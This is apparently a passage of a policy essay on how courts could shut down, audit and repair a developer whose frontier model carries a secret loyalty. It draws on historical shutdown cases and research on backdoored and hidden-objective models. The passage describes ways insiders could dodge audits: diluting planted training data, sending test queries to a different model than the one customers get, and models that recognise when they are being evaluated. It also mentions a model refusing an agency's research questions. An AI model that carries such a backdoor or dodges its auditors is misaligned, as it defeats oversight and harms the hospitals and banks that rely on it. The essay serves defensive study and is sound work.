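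Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, which Epoch AI lists as the property of SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. It therefore gets computers from both an investor and a competitor. If a developer in that position defied a court, each supplier could stop only the machines it owned. When a developer rents from several companies, the court can ask more of them for help, but more of them have to cooperate before everything stops. The suppliers' motives could also be a problem, because an investor would lose money by cutting off the developer, while a competitor might welcome the chance to do so.

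SpaceX owns Colossus 2 and develops its own models. If a company like that ran its models at its own site and refused to stop them, no outside cloud provider could suspend its account. Heim and colleagues wanted their proposed rules to cover developers that supply their own computing, but requiring a company to cut itself off would do little if it was already defying the court's order. The court would have to turn to the network companies and the utility, or send in deputies.

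Some future sites may not need a utility either. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the largest proposed AI campuses would build and run their own power supply, separate from the grid. These are only plans, and a gas-fired plant would still need a gas supplier. But if Acme moved from rented computers on the grid to its own computers with its own power, it would no longer depend on the computers' owner or the electric utility, two of the outsiders best placed to stop it. That would leave the network companies, which can't turn off the chips.

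### San Francisco's network, 2008

In July 2008, San Francisco found that it could not control a computer network it owned, as the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Childs* (2013) describes in detail. For more than a year, Terry Childs, the city's principal network engineer, had been the only person with administrative access to the network, which came to serve more than 65 departments. His supervisor knew this was dangerous but put off confronting him, partly for fear that Childs would retaliate by working less.

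On 9 July, officials told Childs that they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He gave them false ones. Police arrested him on 12 July, and he went to jail with bail set at $5 million. City staff and outside experts meanwhile worked on the network, but they couldn't get administrative access until 21 July, when Childs gave the passwords to the mayor through his lawyer. The first attempt to use them failed, and he had to supply more information.

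The city paid consultants $646,000 and spent staff time worth another $220,000. A jury convicted Childs, and the trial court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,485,791 in restitution.

The network kept working throughout those twelve days, and CIO criticised the city for exaggerating the danger to its systems. But the engineers could not repair the network, change it or add departments to it, and they were afraid to turn it off. Childs had left the main devices so that they would lose their settings if they lost power. Rebuilding those settings would have cost an estimated $300,000 and might have disrupted the city's services for days. When the building's managers planned a power cut for 19 July, the city had it postponed.

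San Francisco could have stopped its network at any time if it had been willing to accept the disruption, but it couldn't run the network without Childs. The case is therefore more worrying for a receiver who hopes to take over Acme's cluster and keep the hospitals supplied than for a marshal who only has to shut it down. It also suggests that jail can work, since Childs gave in after nine days. But he was protecting his job and his pride, and Acme's insiders might have much more to gain by holding out.

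### The CyberBunker raid, 2019

The people who ran CyberBunker, a data centre in western Germany, promised customers they would keep the authorities out. *BGH 3 StR 306/22* (2023), a judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest criminal court, describes the site as a former NATO bunker with five underground floors and more than 300 rooms. The group acquired it in 2013 and rented out servers there, mostly to criminals, under a policy of "stay online, no matter what". It left about 80 per cent of abuse complaints unread, and it ignored police requests for information or deliberately answered them late.

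The group occasionally switched off a customer's server after repeated complaints, but only because it feared that the company connecting the bunker to the internet would block some of its addresses or cut off the whole site. That fear influenced the group more than letters from the police did.

In September 2019, after about five years of investigation, more than 600 officers raided the bunker and took roughly 200 servers, according to DatacenterDynamics. They arrested seven people elsewhere, some of them at a local restaurant. The regional police chief told DW that his officers had "cracked the digital protections of the data center" as well as the physical ones. The police do not appear to have published the operation's cost. Euronews' *German court convicts eight for operating illegal data centre in ex-military bunker* (2021) reported that the trial court convicted all eight defendants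 of belonging to a criminal organisation but acquitted them of being accessories to some 250,000 crimes by their customers. The longest sentence was five years and nine months.

Of the older cases, CyberBunker is the closest to open defiance by people who own their computers, and the state won. The bunker gave its operators little protection once they left it to eat. The site had run for six years by then, though most of the effort went into building a case, which the court has already done in the Acme example. Officers could also carry away CyberBunker's 200 servers, whereas at a site the size of New Carlisle they would have to cut the power and guard the building. Hardly anyone would have complained about losing CyberBunker's services, but people would complain about losing a model that hospitals use.

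### What survived the drone strikes of March 2026

A military attack can also shut down data centres. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck several in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) reported direct hits on two of the company's three "availability zones" in the United Arab Emirates, which are groups of data centres meant to fail independently. Another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. The third Emirati zone kept operating, although the damage elsewhere affected some of its services.

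AWS later said it could not reliably support customers' applications in the Emirates, but that some workloads continued to function normally, according to Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*. Several Gulf companies, including the ride-hailing firm Careem, lost service and then recovered. The news site EnterpriseAM got its pages back by moving to another AWS region and restoring missing data from its local systems.

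*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported in September that customers had permanently lost data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had re-established their operations in other regions by then, according to an AWS update quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

If bombing two of three zones leaves some services running, a court that shuts down one of Acme's sites should expect the model to start running again at another. Authorities would have to shut down every site at about the same time. However, the companies that recovered had help from AWS, which urged them to move and had working machines for them elsewhere. A cloud provider under a court order would refuse to give Acme that help, so the insiders would need spare computers of their own or a provider in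 a country where the order has no force.

### The cost of a shutdown

The strikes also disrupted banking, payments and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) adds that government bodies relied on the damaged services. A court-ordered halt could do similar harm, and Acme's customers would find it harder to avoid. A bank that loses a data centre can run the same software in another one. But the order would stop Acme's model everywhere, so the bank would have to switch to another developer's model and check that it worked with the bank's systems. Those checks could take weeks for software that helps doctors decide whom to treat first. In the meantime, hospital staff would have to do the work by hand, and there might no longer be enough of them.

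The June order is a poor guide to these costs because Anthropic's other models stayed available. There seems to be no good estimate of what it would cost to stop a widely used frontier model and all of the same company's substitutes for it.

A judge might try to limit the damage by letting the hospitals stay connected for a few days while the provider cut off everyone else. That would give the insiders more time and leave patients' records and treatment exposed to a model that the court had found disloyal. Every option does some harm, but cutting the power is clearly the least selective. Epoch AI notes that a single facility can run many workloads or serve several users, so switching off a shared building would also cut off companies with no connection to Acme. It makes sense to suspend Acme's account wherever possible and to cut the power only at sites that Acme alone uses.

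### A gigawatt or a few servers

The New Carlisle data center is too large to hide. Its computing equipment alone could draw more electricity than the city of San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts on average. But running one copy of a model takes very little of that power.

The one-trillion-parameter model in the previous section has weights that take up 2 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them, for a total of 640 gigabytes. Three servers would be slightly too small, but four would hold the weights and leave 560 gigabytes for working data. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two would halve the number of servers, and some newer chips have more than three times as much memory, so a single server might be enough. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use, four servers would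 draw about 32 kilowatts.

One copy can't do very much, though. Suppose it can work on 100 tasks at once, which is a guess and would vary with the length of the tasks. Insiders who wanted a million AI workers, as in Davidson's example, would need 10,000 copies. Those would use 320,000 chips and draw 320 megawatts, nearly a third of New Carlisle's capacity. Selling the model to every bank and hospital that used to rely on it, or training a successor, would also take a large site.

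Mid-sized data centres are the difficult cases. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. The evidence is thin because it comes from one classifier, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site just under the limit could hold about 10,000 H100s, enough to run 312 copies of the example model and work on about 31,000 tasks at once. That wouldn't be enough to run a country, but it could support a lot of hacking. The equipment for 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container, which doesn't stand out from above.

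Concealment makes the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 chips. Sales records help narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

That research is about governments that might cheat on a treaty, but Acme is in a weaker position than a government. It can't close its airspace or order the local utility to keep quiet. American investigators could ask its chip suppliers, its bank and its former employees where the equipment went. They would probably find a large secret cluster, but I would not count on them to find four servers.

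### Off-switches built into chips

Chips that needed permission to keep working would be useful against hidden servers, because nobody would have to find the servers. Designs for such chips exist on paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one in which thousands of small security circuits on each chip keep a usage allowance that runs down as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence with a valid digital signature. The court would only have to make sure that nobody signed the next licence for Acme. The circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors.

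Metering built into the chip still needs research and development, according to Ansari, who cites another assessment that found no working prototypes. Ansari says the H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but engineers designed them for debugging, and they would be weak protection against an owner who wanted to cheat. One estimate in Ansari's paper is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the chips into use. If work began when the paper came out in April 2026, enough chips would be in use between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. Older chips without the feature would keep running in the meantime.

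Ansari also argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. That standard makes sense for a treaty, where a country caught cheating has something to lose. It would do less against Acme's insiders, who are already defying a court in public and may not care if an inspector sees a broken seal.

Whoever holds the signing key can turn off the chips. If the chip maker holds it, one company could halt a large part of the world's AI, and so could anyone who stole the key. If the American government holds it, hospitals in other countries would depend on Washington's goodwill to keep their software working. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a kill switch of some kind. Sharing the key, as in the two-of-three rule discussed earlier, would reduce the danger of abuse but would not make the switch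 more precise, because this sort of licence applies to the chip and not to the model running on it.

### A timed shutdown drill

A regulator could find out much of this by running a drill. It would pick a working cluster and, at a time the developer didn't know, send the shutdown order to the cluster's cloud provider, network companies and utility. The developer's staff would not be allowed to help. Observers would time how long it took for customers to lose access and for the last chip to stop, and how long essential customers then waited for a working substitute. They would also count the unrelated services that went down. A separate team would try to restart the model on other computers.

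A delay in cutting the network would matter most at the start, because the insiders could be copying the weights out. If the network companies took ten minutes to cut the connection, a link that can send the example model in 27 minutes would already have carried a little over a third of the file.

The regulator should repeat the drill without the cloud provider, to test the case where the developer owns its computers. It could begin with a small part of a cluster and workloads that can be interrupted safely, because shutting down a model could disrupt a hospital that unexpectedly depends on it. No frontier developer is known to have gone through such a test. Even successful drills would not show whether authorities could get past locked gates and hostile staff, but they would show whether the cloud provider and the utility know which switch to use.

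## Can authorities check what a model does and whether an order is obeyed?

Suppose Acme's computers have been shut off and it wants its customers back. The company tells the court that it has trained the secret loyalty out of its model, gives the repaired weights to the court's experts, and asks to reconnect the hospitals. The court now has to verify that the model Acme handed over does what the company claims (a behaviour check) and that Acme runs that same model for its customers (an identity check).

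A good result on the behaviour check does not show that Acme is running the model the experts tested, because nothing connects the file in their laboratory to the file on Acme's servers. The experts could find no fault in the repaired weights while the cluster kept answering hospitals with the old ones. Even a perfect identity check would show only that the hospitals were getting the model the experts had tested, which might still contain a backdoor they had missed.

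Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* distinguishes auditing a model from preventing its replacement. Its author suspects that frontier companies audit their finished models but don't reliably prevent anyone from swapping a widely used model for one with different weights or standing instructions. If so, an insider could let auditors approve an honest model and then replace it with one secretly loyal to him. The author thinks this is probably the easiest route to secretly loyal AI, but gives no evidence about particular companies.

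A halt is only partly easier to check. As with Fable 5 in June, outsiders could see that the public service was offline but not whether the company was still using the model internally. An electricity meter would show only that the cluster was busy.

### Audits of models with hidden aims

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a blind exercise run by a group led by Anthropic researchers. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring of its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find it.

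This is some evidence for white-box audits, but the comparison relies on a single unsuccessful team. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The organisers also gave the other teams the real training data, which Acme's insiders would have strong reasons to withhold.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested loyalty to a person, which is closer to the Acme case. They trained three versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage harmful actions that would benefit a particular politician, but only with users who showed certain views. In new conversations with such users, the loyalty appeared about 70 per cent of the time. It appeared at most once in 40 conversations when users did not show those views, and at most once in 100 when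 the conversation concerned a different politician.

The researchers then questioned the models in five ways, such as asking directly about a loyalty or writing the start of the model's answer for it. They collected 30 answers per method from each model and varied how much the auditor knew. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that the model might be secretly loyal to somebody, or when they knew what activated the loyalty but not whom it served. With the same information, Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones. Once auditors knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of answers.

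Seventeen per cent is the share of answers that revealed the loyalty, not the chance that an audit succeeds. An auditor who gets five revealing answers out of thirty has found the loyalty, provided he can recognise them. Lamerton and Roger could recognise them because they had planted the loyalty. In the Acme case, the court's experts would have a similar advantage because the employee's report would name the executives.

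However, the insiders could make the loyalty harder to find. Planted conversations made up about 65 per cent of the original training mix. When the researchers added ordinary conversations to cut that share to between 3 and 12.5 per cent, the loyalty still appeared in 55 to 65 per cent of the relevant cases, but even auditors who knew the politician's name got at most one revealing answer in thirty from any method.

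The Forethought article is more optimistic, and its author thinks black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today. The disagreement may be partly about the kind of loyalty. A model that looked for chances to help its master in every conversation would give auditors much more to notice than one that waited for a rare condition. The article also suggests that few people are in a position to plant a loyalty, so auditors might be able to test for most of them by name. That looks sensible, since names helped Lamerton and Roger's auditors, but such tests would mostly have missed the diluted models. All of these models were also small, the largest being about a thirtieth of the size assumed for Acme's, so a loyalty might be easier or harder to detect in a frontier model.

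### False alarms

A court also needs to know how often an audit would accuse an honest company. After the researchers checked the answers by hand, their five questioning methods produced no false alarms on the ordinary Qwen models. But when Petri was given both the politician's name and the condition, the smallest ordinary model looked loyal to the politician in 70 per cent of its 20 audits, compared with 40 per cent for the version deliberately made loyal. A small model may simply go along with what a persistent questioner suggests.

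Testing other names helps to correct for this. Under fully informed questioning, the middle-sized loyal model gave loyal answers 18 per cent of the time for the politician it was loyal to and 4 to 8 per cent of the time for four others. The experts at Acme should therefore ask the same questions about executives at other companies and check whether the answers differ.

How much a positive audit result proves also depends on what the court already knew, so imperfect audits are better at confirming a specific accusation than at searching a whole industry for wrongdoing. Suppose an audit flags 80 per cent of disloyal models and 5 per cent of honest ones (both figures are made up). If one model in a hundred is disloyal and a regulator audits every company, only about 14 per cent of the flagged models will be disloyal. But if an employee's testimony has already raised the probability of disloyalty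 to 50 per cent, a positive result raises it to 94 per cent.

### Training data and internal workings

An examiner with access to the training data could have become suspicious of models that passed every round of questioning in Lamerton and Roger's study. The researchers had another AI model rate 100 conversations from each training mix for how worrying they were. It picked out planted conversations even when they were rare, though less precisely as their share fell.

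Acme's insiders could remove the planted conversations before handing over the data, but they might not need to. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites experiments in which models picked up traits from data that looked innocent, and concludes that reading the data isn't enough.

Examiners who have the weights can also study what happens inside the model. The research agenda suggests looking for signs that the model treats one person as having a special claim on its actions, compared with similar people. It cautions that these signs may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about the person, and that a loyalty triggered only in narrow circumstances may leave less of a trace. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity found one type of planted backdoor. It is not yet known whether such detectors would work on a model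 trained to evade them.

The examiners' own tools could be compromised too. According to the agenda, 32 poisoned examples were enough in one experiment to put a backdoor into a safety classifier. The classifier otherwise worked almost as well as before, so testers could have missed the backdoor. The agenda recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from someone other than the supplier they are evaluating. The court's experts certainly should not use Acme's model to audit itself.

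Even a successful audit may not show whether anyone intended a model's behaviour. In July 2025, Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended. Outsiders could observe the behaviour, but they would need the company's records or a witness to learn whether someone had deliberately caused it.

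### The Dutch order against Grok

A simple black-box test contradicted a company's claims in a court case in March 2026. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, describes the case, which Offlimits, a Dutch centre on online sexual abuse, and a victims' fund brought against xAI and the social network X. xAI's lawyers argued that the company had introduced strict safeguards on 20 January and that Grok no longer made sexualised images of real people without their consent. The defendants sent Offlimits a categorical written denial on 9 March. That day, Offlimits uploaded a single photograph of a real person, and Grok produced a sexualised video without verifying consent.

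The Amsterdam District Court found that this raised reasonable doubt about the company's assurances. It also noted that xAI had claimed Grok could no longer produce child sexual abuse material, but had also claimed that nobody could technically guarantee this. On 26 March it ordered xAI to stop generating both kinds of material and ordered X to stop offering Grok on its platform while the violations continued. Each defendant faced a penalty of 100,000 euros for each day it disobeyed.

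The test worked because anyone could use the product and anyone who saw the video could recognise the violation. Offlimits also tested the service as customers received it, so it didn't have to worry about whether another version was running. A test for a secret loyalty would have neither advantage, since a bank or hospital harmed by the loyalty may see only plausible advice.

The test could disprove the company's denial, as one forbidden video did, but even a thousand failed attempts would not have proved that Grok could never make one. The court gave the defendants ten working days to confirm in writing to Offlimits how they had complied. That confirmation is still the defendants' own statement, but Offlimits could test it by trying to make another forbidden video. A sworn statement that a company has deleted a file cannot be tested this way.

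### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A company can defeat outside tests if its product can detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully applied the pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions with portable instruments on ordinary roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

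The researchers published this in 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit the cheating to regulators until September 2015. In the meantime, it blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Measurements outside the laboratory had revealed a problem, but Volkswagen explained the cause only after regulators made clear that they would not approve the next year's diesel models for sale.

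For Acme, the equivalent of a road test is to examine the answers that hospitals receive during normal work. An examiner's account would be as easy to recognise as a laboratory, and the research agenda notes that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. Because Acme serves its model over the internet, it could also send each customer's questions to a different model, which Volkswagen could not do with cars that carried their own software.

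### Huawei's source code

Britain had much better access to the telecoms equipment of the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, but still had trouble confirming which code the equipment ran. From 2010, Huawei paid for an evaluation centre in Oxfordshire where British staff with security clearances examined its source code, the instructions that programmers write. Equipment runs machine code, which a company's computers produce from the source code in a process called a build. To show that the equipment in Britain's networks ran code built from the source code they had examined, the staff needed to repeat the build and get the same machine code.

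Huawei's build process was too disorderly for them to do this reliably. In 2018 and 2019, the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks. British officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects they found. Huawei was cooperating and wanted the sales, so its case suggests that bad engineering alone can make an identity check fail.

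Model weights are easier to check in one way, because they don't have to be built from source code and examiners can compare one file directly with another. But British phone companies had Huawei's equipment in their own buildings and could let examiners inspect it, while Acme's hospitals receive only the model's answers over the network.

### Ways to prove which model is running

Examiners can check whether the weights on Acme's cluster are the ones the experts examined by comparing the two files' hashes, short numbers that will almost certainly differ if the files differ at all. But somebody has to compute the hash on the cluster, and a matching file in storage may not be the one used to answer the hospitals.

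Some servers have security hardware that hashes what the machine loads and signs the result with a key that the machine's owner can't read. The signature can show that a particular server loaded the approved model, but Acme could keep that server for inspectors and send the hospitals' questions elsewhere. To prevent this, the hospitals' own software would have to refuse answers from any server without a valid signature. The signature would also have to cover the model's standing instructions as well as its weights.

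*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen, but Ansari considers these ready only if the company running the model cooperates. Ansari says the company could cheat, for example by lying about which model is running, and rates none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Acme is not a state, but its insiders control the servers and have unusually capable AI to help them. The ratings are mostly one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

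A cruder method needs no special hardware. The hospitals keep a random sample of their questions and the answers they received, and the experts run the same questions through the approved weights and compare the answers. If 1 per cent of answers came from a different model, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such answer. If the insiders switched models for only one answer in 10,000, such as answers about an investigation of Acme, the hospitals would need a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance.

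The experts would also have to recognise the odd answer. Models choose their words partly at random, so answers to the same question differ even when nothing is wrong. On ordinary conversations, Lamerton and Roger's loyal models made almost the same word-by-word predictions as the originals. The experts could compare answers much more precisely if they knew the random choices behind each one, but they would have to get those from Acme.

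### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, American courts heard a dispute over what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*, the department argued in court that Anthropic could insert a backdoor or a "kill switch" because it sets the model's weights. According to a court filing reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company replied that it had no kill switch and could not see or control its models once the department had deployed them. It added that the department could test the models before deploying them.

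On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to a deployed model. The military's version of Claude includes a tool that records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't change what the model does. Anthropic also can't enforce its usage restrictions technically, because they exist only in a contract. Lin found that the department's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works" (quoted in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*).

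By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them. She noted that the department kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic straight after the designation, which gave little sign that it feared sabotage.

The ruling is good evidence that a customer can block a supplier's access to a deployed model. The military uses Claude through other companies' platforms, so Anthropic cannot swap it unnoticed, whereas Acme could do so with a model on its own cluster. But a secret loyalty needs no access after delivery, because its makers put it into the weights beforehand. Lin did not have to decide whether the Pentagon's tests would find one. The government's concession is less reassuring than it sounds, because it also leaves open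 how well anyone could check the other black boxes.

The department won under a different statute on 25 September. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that any person may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Two of the three appeals judges held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model at the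 time, according to Lin's order.

The dispute was still open in November. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

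If the September ruling survives, the department could stop buying Acme's model on a reasonable suspicion, without proving that it contained a backdoor. That would protect the military but not the banks and hospitals. It would also let officials exclude an honest company whose restrictions they disliked, as Anthropic says they did to it.

### The access that matters, and how to test it

A complete record of the training data would help the court most in checking the model's behaviour, provided that the record began before the dispute and the insiders couldn't edit it. Independent evaluators inside the company could confirm that the record was complete if they were present during training. Forethought's author wants companies to keep such records, but expects that if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, they are more likely to have only audits and protection against swaps, which the author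 doubts will be enough in the long run.

The identity check requires someone other than Acme to control the machines or collect the answers. A cloud provider could load the approved weights itself and lock Acme out, much as the military's suppliers do with Claude. The court would then have to trust the provider, but the provider has less to hide than Acme does.

Forethought proposes contests in which one team plants hidden behaviour, another tries to find it, and both improve their methods over time. To be useful to a court, a contest would need a frontier-sized model and an independent organiser to plant loyalties in some copies and leave others clean. Auditors with different kinds of access would examine the copies without knowing which were clean. They would have to clear 59 clean models in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they wrongly flag fewer than 5 per cent of clean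 models. The organiser should also swap the model in a running service without warning and time how long the checkers take to notice. The people planting the loyalties should know the auditors' methods, because Acme's engineers probably would.

This would require somebody to build powerful, secretly loyal models. A reader of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* objected that such research could also help attackers. A co-author agreed, and suggested that researchers could publish how the models behave without describing how they made them.

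## Can authorities undo backdoors that are already in use?

Suppose the audit confirms that Acme's model favours its executives, and the court's experts have a working copy of the weights. By then, banks, hospitals and agencies have used the model for a year. They still run software it wrote, and Acme has used the model to help build its next one. The court has four ways to repair the damage.

| Remedy | What the court must know | Who must cooperate |
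|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Which customers and products use it | Whoever runs the servers, and customers, who need a substitute |
| Retrain the model | What the backdoor does and, ideally, what activates it | Someone with the weights, a cluster and the skill to train a large model |
| Return to an earlier version | When the tampering began | Whoever holds an intact old copy |
| Rebuild from trusted parts | Which data, code and tools are clean | Data suppliers, engineers and the owner of a very large cluster |

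Withdrawal requires the least knowledge, because it works equally well against a backdoor that nobody understands. Its main cost is the disruption to customers.

Returning to an earlier version takes relatively little work, since developers normally save copies of a model as they train it. But the court has to decide how far back to go. If Acme's engineers began tampering in March, the copy from February should be safe, but the evidence that they began in March may come from records those same engineers kept. A copy that is too recent still contains the loyalty, while one that is too old lacks abilities the hospitals rely on. If an outsider had recorded each copy's hash when Acme made it, the court could confirm that nobody had altered the file since, though not that the model was free of tampering at that point.

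The most thorough remedy is to train a replacement model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, note that a defender with clean data can always ignore a suspect model and train a new one. For a frontier model, that would take an enormous computing cluster, and most companies that own one are Acme's competitors or suppliers. If a competitor already sells a comparable model, the court would do better to let the hospitals switch to it.

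Retraining would keep Acme's product in use at a small fraction of the cost of rebuilding, so a lot depends on whether it works.

### Retraining when the trigger is known

Researchers found in 2024 that hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training. Newer methods remove it more effectively, especially if the people using them know the trigger, the input that activates the backdoor.

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested six backdoors in each of two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The backdoors made a model insult the user, refuse an ordinary request or insert a secret key into code. The triggers initially worked about 99 per cent of the time. The researchers compared each model's internal activity with and without the trigger, then edited the weights to cancel the difference. This cut the average success rate to 1.7 per cent on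 Gemma and 5 per cent on Qwen, and the models lost less than 1 per cent of their ability on standard tests. Training the models further on clean examples instead left the triggers working 69 per cent of the time on Gemma and 65 per cent on Qwen. A rival method cut the rate on Gemma to 5 per cent, but the model lost 14.8 per cent of its ability.

The edit can also damage a model's other safeguards. In both models, the internal activity behind the backdoor overlapped with the activity that makes the model refuse harmful requests. When Kim and colleagues cancelled one of Gemma's backdoors without protecting refusals, the share of harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. Protecting refusals reduced the increase to about 6 points. The court's experts would therefore have to retest everything else about Acme's model after removing the loyalty.

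A small remaining success rate may still be too high. If each attempt had an independent 1.7 per cent chance of working, an insider who tried 100 times would have about an 82 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In these tests, the edit did reduce the code backdoors' success rate to zero in both models. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same result for two types of attack on models that write by filling in blanks, once the defenders had identified the trigger.

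The insiders might also have many triggers that follow a secret rule, so that blocking one would leave the others. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a model learned such a rule only from labelled training examples, an examiner with the weights and an equally large set of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. But the examiner needs representative examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and Acme's insiders would not supply them. The proof also doesn't apply to backdoors written directly into the weights, and it doesn't show that an examiner who reconstructs the rule can remove the behaviour.

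### Retraining when nobody knows the trigger

The experts at Acme would probably know whom the loyalty serves but not everything that activates it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether a loyalty can be removed without knowing its trigger. Two sets of experiments from June 2026 suggest that it sometimes can.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to weaken a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The researchers added a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. They used versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The training reduced the unknown triggers' success rate from between 55 and 93 per cent to between 0 and 7 per cent. Llama and Qwen stayed about as useful as before,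 while Mistral's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. Training Llama to refuse harmful requests, without adding a second backdoor, left its backdoors working 24 to 88 per cent of the time.

The method requires the defender to know what the unknown backdoor is for. When the two backdoors had different purposes, removing one did not reliably remove the other. In the Acme case, the court knows that the model favours the executives, but that could mean anything from hiding evidence to recommending a bad loan. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method on a backdoor that makes a model loyal to a person, or against an attacker who had prepared for it.

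In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied up to eight backdoors at once in six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and removed them one at a time. In the larger Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived when the researchers removed others, and further training on clean text alone removed none of the backdoors. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another only when it changed the model's internal activity in much the same way as removing the other directly. Examiners who see one backdoor disappear therefore can't assume that the rest have gone. All the triggers the researchers added were sequences of three unusual words, so some of the suppression of other backdoors may come from the model learning to ignore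 that pattern.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two methods for removing backdoors without knowing the trigger failed on backdoors in the embedding layer, the part of a model that turns words into numbers.

A judge who only suspects a backdoor might order retraining as a precaution, if it would do no harm to a model without one. *Plato's Form* (2026) reports that its cleaning method preserved the usefulness of models that had never had a backdoor. That result would make the order easier to justify, but the judge still could not tell the hospitals that their model was safe.

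### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether a defender can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

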